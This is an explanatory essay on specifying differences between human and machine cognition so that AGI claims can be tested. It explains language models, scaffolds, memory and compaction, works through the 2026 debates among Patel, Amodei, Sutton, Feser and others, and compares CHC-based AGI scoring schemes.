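# Specifying differences between human and machine cognition to test claims about AI capability

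## What is being compared: people, models and systems built around models

A capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can or cannot do something at a stated level, usually a human one. Those who hold that AI has caught up with people point to tasks on which a system equals or beats them. Those who deny it point to something that people have and the system supposedly lacks, such as a memory that lasts from one week to the next, or agency, the capacity to pursue goals through action. Both groups are comparing human and machine cognition, and nobody can check such a comparison without knowing what is being compared.

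The release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 set off a typical exchange about whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI as intelligent as people) had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the era of AGI had begun. He emphasized the model's skill at operating a computer, often at "superhuman speed". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales replied, in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that he was confident there were trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

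People seem to be the only available standard for judging machine intelligence, since intelligence has no unit of its own. Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it works autonomously and does better than humans at most of the work that has economic value. But "humans" is an imprecise standard. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that before calling a system smarter than humans, she would need to know which humans, at what, under what conditions, and with what tools, memory or other "scaffolding". Newcomers will need the last item explained most, because "the AI" can mean either a trained network alone or the network together with a good deal of ordinary software.

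Suppose a client tells a small firm's assistant on Monday that she wants her letters short, with the price in the first line, and on Friday the assistant has to write to her. A competent person would easily follow her instructions. Whether an AI assistant would follow them depends on how it was built.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network that takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, write this as P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. To produce an answer, software repeatedly runs the network, picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text.

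The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The network predicts the next token of an existing text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text. Further training, on following instructions or solving problems, changes the weights again. After training, the weights normally stay the same during ordinary use.

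The network alone therefore keeps no information from one call to the next, a call being one run of the model on one input. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe a model as a function, f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. Running f does not change f. Sumers and colleagues call such a model "stateless". A chatbot seems to remember what its user wrote ten minutes ago only because software resends the earlier conversation with each new message.

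There is a limit to how much the software can send. Every model has a context window, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines as the maximum number of tokens for one call, input and output together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets this out as a budget:

C ≥ S + M + T + H + R

Here C is the size of the window, S the standing instructions, M any stored material the software has fetched, T the descriptions of available tools, H the history so far and R the room reserved for the answer. H grows with every exchange, while C stays fixed. Anything that falls outside the window has no effect on the answer.

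In function notation, Friday's letter is f(p), apart from chance in picking tokens. Monday's conversation can therefore affect Friday's letter only if something puts a trace of that conversation into p or changes f.

A great deal can happen through p alone. If a prompt gives a few English words with their French translations and then the word "cheese", a large enough model will continue with "fromage" without being told that the task is translation. This is in-context learning, in which information in the context window improves performance while the weights stay the same. The effect can be large. Van Duijn and colleagues recount a 2022 experiment on GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics word problems, in which a model's accuracy rose from 16% to 47% when the worked examples in its prompts showed the intermediate steps and not just the final answers.

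What a model learns within a conversation is also temporary. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, describes co-writing essays with a model. Its first suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph improve. This improvement is lost when the session ends, because the next conversation begins from the same weights and an empty history.

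### The software around the model

A model on its own only produces text. To let it send letters or read files, developers wrap it in a program called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold assembles the prompt, stores information between calls, runs tools and carries out actions. Engineers use "agent" to mean a model plus a scaffold.

The model and the scaffold work in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model's output names a tool and the input for it, for instance a query to the firm's price list. The scaffold detects this request, runs the query and adds the result to the context. It then calls the model again, and the next output may be another request or the finished letter. *MAPLE* (2026), a proposal for the design of agents, credits this pattern of thought, action and observation to an earlier system, ReAct. Only the scaffold has direct access to the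 price list and the post.

Loops like this fill a context window fast. In *Context engineering*, a guide published by the AI company Anthropic, Isabella He (2026) builds a research agent that has to compare eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. Every document the agent opens is added to its context, so the eight take up about 329,000 tokens before it starts writing the comparison. Much of a scaffold's work is therefore controlling what goes into the window, and two techniques for doing this are very common.

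Retrieval means fetching stored information and placing it in the context when it seems relevant. The store may be a database, a folder of documents or a log of earlier conversations. The search may simply match keywords, or it may use more elaborate criteria. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation that Sumers and colleagues discuss, ranked stored events by recency, importance and relevance. An item that the search misses has no effect on the answer.

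In compaction, as *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) defines it, the scaffold replaces the older part of the history with a shortened version when the history nears the limit of the window, and the work continues from there. Several widely used coding agents do this automatically at a set number of tokens, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of their source code, and only one of them, Gemini CLI, checks the summary afterwards. The summary loses detail, which may include detail the agent still needs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, warn that a fixed trigger can go off in the middle of a derivation or a search and throw away partial results. Something similar happened to Patel with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which undid an optimisation he had worked hard on with it because the summary had left out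 the reason for it.

### From Monday to Friday

For the bare model, p contains only the request someone types on Friday for a letter to the client. The model writes the letter in whatever style its weights make likely for business letters. The letter might happen to be short and open with the price, but not because of anything that happened on Monday.

If the software keeps the whole week's conversation and sends it again on Friday, Monday's remark is in p, and the letter will probably come out as the client wants it, although the weights have not changed. The model may still fail to use the remark. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) cites findings that models make worse use of evidence in the middle of a long prompt than at either end, and that the effective context is often far shorter than the advertised one. A passing remark on Monday, followed by four days of other business, is therefore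 badly placed. If the week's conversation exceeds the limit, it is compacted, and the client's wish survives only if the summary includes it. If someone opens a fresh session on Friday morning, the assistant is a bare model again.

A notes file works around that last problem. On Monday the model's output includes a request to save a line, "client wants short letters, price first", and the scaffold writes it to disk. On Friday the scaffold loads the file, or the model requests it, and the line enters the context of a session that otherwise contains nothing about Monday. Isabella He's research agent has two tools for taking notes. One records findings that last only until the session ends. The other writes to files that a second session can open, so that it can build on the first session's findings without redoing the reading. Saving notes to a file can still fail if nobody writes the note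 on Monday, if the note leaves out the part about the price, or if nothing on Friday causes the scaffold to fetch it.

The remaining possibility is to change f by training the model further on Monday's exchange, or on letters corrected to the client's taste, which changes the weights. If this works, Friday's prompt need not mention her preference. Developers rarely do this for a single remark. Sumers and colleagues call such training a costly way for an agent to learn, and van Duijn and colleagues think that for most applications it will not finish before the user notices a delay. With four days to spare here, a likelier problem is that letters to other clients may turn curt as well. Training on new material can also damage what a model could do before, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

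The human colleague hears the client on Monday and on Friday writes a short letter with the price at the top. She may also forget, or rely on a sticky note on her screen, which is arguably not any of the several kinds of human memory. Patel is impressed less by people's recall than by how they build up a sense of the job, look into their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. The colleague might guess that this client is always in a hurry, and start leaving the client shorter phone messages too. Patel doubts that written notes can replace this kind of learning. He asks his readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions about what went wrong.

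The saxophone example is a good illustration, but it favors his conclusion, because playing an instrument is among the hardest skills to put into words, while a preference about letters can be written down in full. His other evidence is his own experience of about a hundred hours with the models of mid-2025. He has kept this view, though, and argues in *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term* (2025) that AI companies would have little reason to train so many separate office skills into their models in advance if the models were about to learn on the job.

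In *What is agent memory?*, Stephen Downes (2026) argues that a person's weights are never frozen: "The model is the memory." He says the brain has no separate system for storing and retrieving memories, and that people have such a system only outside the brain, in sticky notes, textbooks and alarm clocks. If he is right, the colleague is much more like the assistant with updated weights than the one with a notes file, even when the two write the same letter.

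A long context, a notes file and altered weights can all lead an assistant to write the same short letter with the price in the first line, so someone who reads only the letter cannot tell which of them was responsible. Saying that the assistant "has memory" or "has none" leaves three questions open.

One unknown is whether the assistant remembered the client's actual words, a summary of them, or only the instruction, with no record of who gave it or when. The letter does not show which, but asking the assistant on Friday what the client said on Monday would.

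Another question is what the system learned, if anything. It can reproduce an instruction without doing the job better because of it. A fair test would be to give it a second kind of document for the same client, or to count how many corrections she still has to make a month later. A system might pass without new weights. The learning component in *MAPLE*, which its designers keep separate from the memory component, extracts patterns from past interactions without any further training of the model.

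To find out which part of the system kept the letter short, we can delete the notes file and run Friday's task again. If the letter comes out long, the preference for short letters reached the model through the file, and the model alone would have failed. Whether that counts against the assistant depends on whether the file is part of the assistant, and people disagree about that.

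## Turning a claimed difference into a testable statement

The assistant with the notes file wrote the letter the client wanted, but someone at the firm may still say that it does not really learn. Nobody can test that remark as it stands, because the speaker can dismiss any improvement next month as mere retrieval, and the assistant's defenders can blame any decline on the search settings. We first have to turn the remark into a specified difference, which names the system, the ability, the comparison group, the conditions, the measure and the result that would refute it.

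### The six fields

A testable statement should first specify the system it describes, because people often agree on everything else. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Write Things Down*, defines AGI as AI that learns continuously. By his definition GPT-6 Astra is not AGI, since its weights do not change in use, and the notes that coding agents write for themselves only simulate learning. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) accepts the definition, but he finds his own coding agent's memory, 7 megabytes of small text files, "almost indistinguishable from learning". The two may not disagree about anything observable, because Thompson is talking about the model and Reece about the model with its files.

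The ability needs a narrower name than "learning", which can mean keeping a fact, improving with practice, or picking up a new skill without losing an old one. François Chollet, who designs reasoning tests for AI, asked Patel how learning on the fly differs from adapting to a new task, because the two sounded the same to him. For the firm's assistant, a narrower name might be "needing fewer corrections on this client's letters after a month of feedback".

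The comparison group should be people in a similar position, in this case employees in their first month rather than the partner who has known the client for twenty years. Published schemes are often vague about this. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems from "emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, to "superhuman". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) notes that they did not say which tasks to use or how to establish the human levels.

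Conditions and resources cover time, tools, feedback and access to information. Thompson's evidence against current models was that in August Claude gave him bad advice about a home server, because its knowledge of memory prices ended in January. He does not say whether Claude could look up current prices. A person with no news since January would have made the same mistake.

The test should measure the ability as directly as possible. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with a good exam score cannot necessarily do what a person with that score can do. Counting corrections on new letters is therefore a better measure than quizzing the assistant about the client's tastes.

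Finally, the speaker should specify what result would refute the claim before anyone runs the test. In this example, it could be that the number of corrections the assistant needs falls by at least as much as the number the new employees need. If no result would make the speaker withdraw the claim, it may still be a serious one, but the speaker has to support it with an argument instead of a test.

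### Four kinds of difference

Suppose the assistant passes, and the speaker replies that she didn't mean the number of corrections. She may have meant another kind of difference. People and machines can differ in their results, the pattern of their responses, their internal mechanisms, and their efficiency, meaning the data, time or money they need.

Two systems can get equal results without working the same way. AlphaGo and AlphaZero both played Go better than any person, but as Patel recalls in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, AlphaGo started from human games while AlphaZero learned from scratch. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a more extreme case in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026). A table with a stored reply to every possible input could pass any typed test without being intelligent at all. He grants that such a table might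 have to be larger than the visible universe, but his point is conceptual, and the example shows that behaviour never guarantees a particular mechanism. Behaviour can still be evidence for one, and Maudlin himself treats the question as a matter of weighing all the evidence.

The reverse inference also fails. Frozen weights are a fact about mechanism and do not imply that the assistant's corrections will stop decreasing.

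Two systems can also make the same number of errors but in different places. In the same discussion, the philosopher Elisa Freschi argues that language models make kinds of mistakes that people do not. Another reader suggests that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her own answers are weak, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. We can easily test this by asking both how confident they are in each answer and comparing their confidence with their actual errors. A difference would show how far to trust each one's confidence, but not which of them knows more.

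Efficiency is harder to interpret. Models train on trillions of tokens, far more language than any child hears. Freschi takes this gap as a sign that infants recognise patterns in a way that models do not. The gap is some evidence of a different mechanism, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. In Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that a model starts from random weights while a brain starts with evolved structure. He places training somewhere between evolution and human learning.

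Definitions of AGI divide along similar lines. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) distinguish definitions based on performance from those based on process, and prefer the latter. They list six components of true intelligence and call one, "Interconnectedness", unmeasurable, so the measure field is empty for a claim that machines lack it.

A speaker who says that machines do not learn may mean that they do not learn yet or that they cannot in principle. A failed test can support the first claim, for one system on one date. The second claim also covers systems nobody has built, so no number of failed tests can establish it. It needs an argument from a property that all systems of the kind share. The explanation of why the bare model cannot act on Monday's conversation is such an argument. It holds for a model of any size, but it stops applying once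 a scaffold puts a note into the prompt. To establish that language models cannot learn on the job, someone would have to show that no scaffold and no further training could supply what is missing.

### The case that human-level AI is already here

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require both breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each domain.

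Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and his co-authors use. The lowest, at the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and his co-authors hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that few people would reach the third. They argue that we infer other people's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside the head, and should judge machines the same way.

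They argue largely by rejecting requirements. A generally intelligent system need not be perfect or master every field, since no person meets either standard. It need not work like a brain. It also doesn't need a body, because Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

They concede that present models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user sets them a task. But they write that "intelligence does not require autonomy", and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Will Conner, a reader of Daily Nous, finds this argument far too quick. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in response to new situations. Whether a system forms such goals is testable, and the two sides seem to expect the same result. They disagree about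 whether "intelligence" requires it, which no experiment can settle.

On learning, they answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level is as good as one who took a single year. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers a lower level from lower efficiency, but it does not help with a job that requires learning during the work. Another reader, David Duffy, makes a related point about memory. He compares models that cannot recall earlier conversations to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, who he says can still be generally intelligent. That seems right, but an employer might still hesitate to give them a job that requires remembering events from the previous week.

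The comment's best choice is to compare AI with an individual person, since many objections implicitly demand more than any individual can do. Its weak point is the refuting result. The authors hold that any exact threshold is arbitrary and that no single test is definitive, which is reasonable for a vague concept but leaves it unclear how many failures would count against their claim. The ability they are claiming also shifts. Daniel Story, another reader, notes that they define general intelligence by what humans can do and then call it bias to include tasks that need a body.

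### Which objections a test could settle

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if those tasks are simply the ones that need intelligence. He also argues that the definition includes imitations, just as "a yellowish metal" is too broad a definition of gold. He would define intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence, as a stage magician simulates magic.

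Part of Feser's argument is testable. He says that AI programs often make mistakes on sentences where a word doesn't express its usual concept. We could write a few hundred such sentences and compare the models' errors with people's. But he adds that fixing the errors would only make the simulation more convincing. The models' errors therefore shouldn't count as evidence for his view unless success on the test would count against it.

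The remaining argument is conceptual, and he presents it as such. It depends on whether a process that responds only to the form of symbols could ever amount to grasping their meaning. One of his readers asks how people manage it, since they too learn language from sounds, marks and other people's behaviour. Another asks him to name something that computers will never be able to do. Unless he names something, his position is compatible with any performance by a computer.

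William Briggs, who agrees with Feser, wants a practical test that both sides could accept. In *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, he proposes training a model on nothing beyond high-school algebra, shutting off further input, and seeing whether it arrives at complex numbers or calculus. New theorems of the familiar kind would not count. It is clear what result would refute the claimed difference, but the conditions are hard to enforce. A reader points out that most algebra textbooks already define complex numbers, and that companies would start from existing models, which have already been trained on far more than algebra.

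Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, a Tech Policy Press reply to the *Nature* comment, objects that engineers build language models to produce the signs of thought, so using those signs to judge the models is circular. Part of this objection is serious and testable. If developers train a model towards a test, its score on that test stops being good evidence of the wider ability, and a new test that they could not train for would show how much the score overstates that ability.

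Salvaggio also says that a model which passes the bar exam behaves only "as if" it knows the law, and that current systems do not behave even that way where legal practice requires valuing truth. The second claim can be tested, for instance by counting invented citations in briefs written by models and by junior lawyers. But if a model behaves just as someone who knows the law would, no test can show that it is only acting "as if" it does. Salvaggio allows that this distinction hardly matters for computer code, because code either runs or does not. His worry about lonely people who feel consoled by a chatbot while growing more isolated can also be tested, by following users over time. His claim about whether the machine offers them "presence" cannot be tested until he says what would count as evidence for it.

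In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that optimization for predicting tokens sufficiently explains what language models do, so we need not add intelligence to the explanation. He does not call AGI impossible in principle, but he asks for evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. If we take this condition literally, no computer program could ever meet it, and neither could people once neuroscience was complete. His argument is stronger if he means that the training objective already explains the models' abilities. That is an empirical claim, and Bergen disputes it, telling Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

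### Critics who name a gap

Patel's complaint about learning on the job, by contrast, is about results. He says a model starts out better than many people at a task but is no better months later. He does not deny that models are intelligent, and wrote in 2025 that they really do reason. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role. Only his adverbs, "organically" and "seamlessly", have no obvious measure.

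Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to build AI that learns in real time, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. He founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton says that all learning is continual and that the phrase "continual learning" should be unnecessary. If learning is continual by definition, a model with frozen weights is not learning, whatever it does, so the claim that it doesn't learn can't be tested.

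Their "big world hypothesis" is more useful. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need constant updating. If so, a system with frozen weights should fall behind an otherwise equal system that keeps training, and fall further behind the more its surroundings change. If the frozen system kept up by using notes and a long context, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Their target of a trillion-parameter mind running on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, is an efficiency claim that would be easy to check once the machine exists. Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, but he doesn't state how this is measured.

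Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as just as inevitable in modern language models as in the tiny networks where researchers first saw it over 35 years ago. Both may be right, since Sutton is talking about what a changed training method could do and the article is about existing models. In the design Sutton favours, described in the talk abstract *The Oak Architecture*, every component learns continually and every weight has its own adjustable learning rate.

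Patel agrees with much of Sutton's diagnosis but, unlike Sutton, does not insist on a particular mechanism. He would not be surprised if fairly simple additions to language models reproduced continual learning, and he warns against defining an ability by the process we think is needed to build it.

Amodei doubts that the gap matters much. In the interview with Patel, he compares in-context learning to human learning on the job, but calls it a little weaker and shorter-term. He says a million tokens is what a person might read in days or weeks. He thinks that broad training together with in-context learning "may just be enough" and that longer contexts are a matter of engineering, though he says Anthropic is working on continual learning anyway. Patel replies that people report models getting worse as contexts grow very long. Amodei attributes some of this to models training on shorter contexts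 than they later have to handle. Nathan Lambert reached a view similar to Amodei's in his newsletter Interconnects in 2025, arguing that Patel describes a systems problem, because nobody has yet given a model all the context of their job.

### Patel's objection with every field filled in

Patel's example is a video editor who, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience. Patel asked Amodei when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI that had each worked for him that long. The test below is one way to make his question precise.

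| Field | Specification |
|---|---|
| System | One fixed version of a leading model, with any notes, retrieval, long context or automatic further training; nobody improves its notes or prompts by hand |
| Ability | Getting better at editing one channel's videos through ordinary work and feedback |
| Comparison group | Professional editors who start on the same day and are new to the channel |
| Conditions and resources | Six months; the same footage, deadlines, comments and past episodes for both; both may ask questions; the tester records cost |
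| Measure | Corrections per episode on new episodes in month six, and Patel's blind choice between finished edits |
| Refuting result | The experienced AI needs no more corrections than the experienced editors, its gain from experience is at least half of theirs, and Patel shows no preference for the human edits |

The gain from experience needs a control, since the episodes in month six might just be easier. In month six, therefore, newly hired editors and a fresh copy of the AI with an empty memory edit the same episodes. For people and AI alike, the gain is

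G = C(new) − C(experienced)

where C is the average number of corrections per episode. The threshold of one half is a judgement, and Patel might want a higher one.

Suppose new editors need 40 corrections and experienced ones need 10, a gain of 30. If a fresh copy of the AI needs 30 and an experienced copy needs 26, the AI's gain is 4 and Patel's objection stands. If the experienced copy needs only 10, the gain is 20, and the objection fails for this job provided the blind choice shows no preference. If the fresh copy needs only 12 and the experienced copy 10, the AI can do the job with almost no learning. Patel would then be right about the missing ability but wrong that it keeps him from handing over the work. This result would fit Amodei's view best.

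If the AI succeeded entirely by using a notes file, that would still refute Patel, who predicted that written summaries of experience would be brittle outside software engineering. It would not count against Thompson's claim, which is about the weights. An AI that matched the editors only after receiving ten times as many comments would fail this test, though it might pass one without a limit on feedback.

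Even a long context might not hold six months of useful comments and transcripts. Six months is about 125 working days, so if this material came to 30,000 tokens a day, the total would be 3.75 million, well over the million tokens Amodei mentions, even without video. In a comment on Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that simple further training, which the AI could probably run itself, would solve Patel's podcast tasks. He sees the remaining gaps, in checking one's own work and in learning from few examples, as matters of degree.

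Amodei answered Patel's question with a hunch of one to three years from February 2026, which he gave about even odds. He and Patel therefore disagree mainly about the date, and both could use the same test to settle it.

### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard, and both have done it. Amodei predicted in 2023 that within three years an hour's conversation with an AI would be hard to tell from one with a generally well-educated person. In 2026 Patel told Amodei that the prediction had been right. Patel said he was still unsatisfied, because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work. The conversation test turned out to be a poor proxy for the ability to do that work.

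People who announce success have instead lowered the standard. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could both read Shakespeare and "grease a car". Mitchell told Scientific American that when machines kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world and narrowed to what a person can do at a computer. Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, by Thompson's count his second such announcement that year.

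Changing a standard is legitimate when a test turns out to measure the wrong thing, as long as whoever changes it first admits the old result. Patel granted the prediction about conversation before he asked for something harder, which specified a job and a period of six months. Amodei would have had good reason to complain if Patel had instead said that the conversations were never really convincing.

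## Choosing which human abilities to test

The video-editing test would settle a claim about one job. The claim that AI has reached human-level intelligence is much broader. Chen and his co-authors make this claim, and they require breadth as well as depth. Testing it requires a list of abilities. "AI is as intelligent as a person" then becomes ten or fifty smaller statements, such as "this system is at least as good as these people at recalling a story two days later", each with its own measure and a result that would refute it. A system can pass some of these tests and fail others, and two people who disagree about the whole claim can find out which parts they disagree about.

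The choice of abilities to test can determine whether a system appears to match people. Exams favor systems trained on most of the written record, while tasks that new employees learn in their first month favor people. Whoever chooses the abilities therefore needs a reason other than the result they expect. Psychologists already have a list of abilities, which they drew up to compare people with one another.

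### Broad and narrow abilities

For over a century, psychologists have given sets of mental tests to large groups of people. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but scores on some tests are more closely correlated than scores on others. For example, the size of someone's vocabulary is a better guide to how much history they know than to how fast they can cross out every letter "a" on a page.

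Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that would produce such a pattern of correlations. With a single factor, a person's score on test i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the person's level on the factor, αᵢ reflects how easy the test is, and λᵢ, the loading, is how strongly the score depends on the factor. εᵢ is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests that share only this factor is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. The analyst estimates the loadings from the observed correlations, and adds more factors if one does not fit them.

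Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines the results of many such analyses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes the theory as having three levels. General intelligence is at the top. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, memory and processing speed. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a rule from examples or scanning a picture for an object. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme, though some psychologists criticize it.

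CHC theory describes how people differ. If all healthy adults have about the same level of an ability, their scores on it hardly vary, and factor analysis will not detect it, however important it is. This mattered little while psychologists were only comparing people with each other.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) adapts CHC theory to machines. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to shape the current version of the theory, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. The paper defines AGI as a system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. A system can earn up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities, and 100 points means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

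| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Top marks in school-leaving science exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving word problems, up to multivariate calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answering questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
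| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a short story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil for one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tracing a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech in a noisy room | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each broad ability divides into narrower ones worth a few points each, usually with a pass mark. The pass marks come from many sources, so "well-educated adult" means something different from one ability to another. In the science exams, a system needs a mark that about the top fifth of candidates get, while in the speed tests it only has to match the average well-educated adult. On Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a patterned grid, a system gets nothing below the human median, half marks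 from the median, and full marks from the 90th percentile. A person would have to be good at nearly everything to score 100. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that this is more than a college degree implies, and they report no score for any actual person.

Many pass marks are all or nothing, so a system can score zero on a task it can partly do. Memory retrieval, for example, includes four points for not making things up, which a system earns only if it invents answers to fewer than 5% of a set of factual questions. GPT-5 earned none of the four, but it would still have earned none if it had invented answers to 6%. The scheme also leaves room for judgement because it is a set of task descriptions rather than a fixed exam, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to arrive at somewhat different totals.

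OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra since these scores were published, but Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still shows only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a later total under their scheme. There are newer results for some of its parts. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, their own versions of Raven's matrices and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In the card test, the player must infer a sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong", and notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 scored zero for this under the Hendrycks scheme in 2025. When Haznitrama and colleagues described the cards in words, the best models did at least as well as the eleven people tested. Their results cannot be converted into that scheme's points because the scoring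 differs, but GPT-5's zero is probably out of date.

### Three ways to add up one profile

The total of 57 is a plain sum, so a point counts the same whichever ability it comes from. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory storage would score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability as well as the total. They weighted the ten abilities equally because they had no evidence for any other weighting. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts other test results, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that this holds for AI.

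Someone who thinks that storing memories is a job for ordinary software might leave that row out. The other nine scores add up to 57 out of 90, or about 63%. This assumes that the omitted ability has no bearing on the claim. If David Duffy is right about people with Korsakoff's syndrome, that assumption may be reasonable for a claim about intelligence, but hardly for a claim about work.

A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

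(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

This assumes that every ability on the list is indispensable, so high scores on other abilities can't make up for a zero on one. It also gives GPT-4 a score of 0, which hides all the progress between the two models.

Fourati thinks that the sum is much too lenient, and he treats these rules as points on one scale. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores as percentages, his generalized mean is

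M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

M(p) is the ordinary average when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He points out that 24% is closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because there is no reason percentages of such different things should agree.

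The scores his method produces also depend on how he handles zeros. He replaces them with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0. Replacing them with 1% of full marks would have given it about 39%.

The way the list divides memory matters just as much. It counts storage and retrieval as separate abilities, on which GPT-5 scores 0 and 4 points. If we merged them and used the average, 2 points, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54%, even though the model had not changed. The plain percentage would rise only from 57 to 61. Anyone who uses the geometric mean therefore needs a good argument for each ability on the list as well as for the rule itself.

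### Google DeepMind's list

DeepMind's 2023 levels of AGI specified neither the tasks nor the human standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes how the company could specify both. It lists ten faculties, based on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

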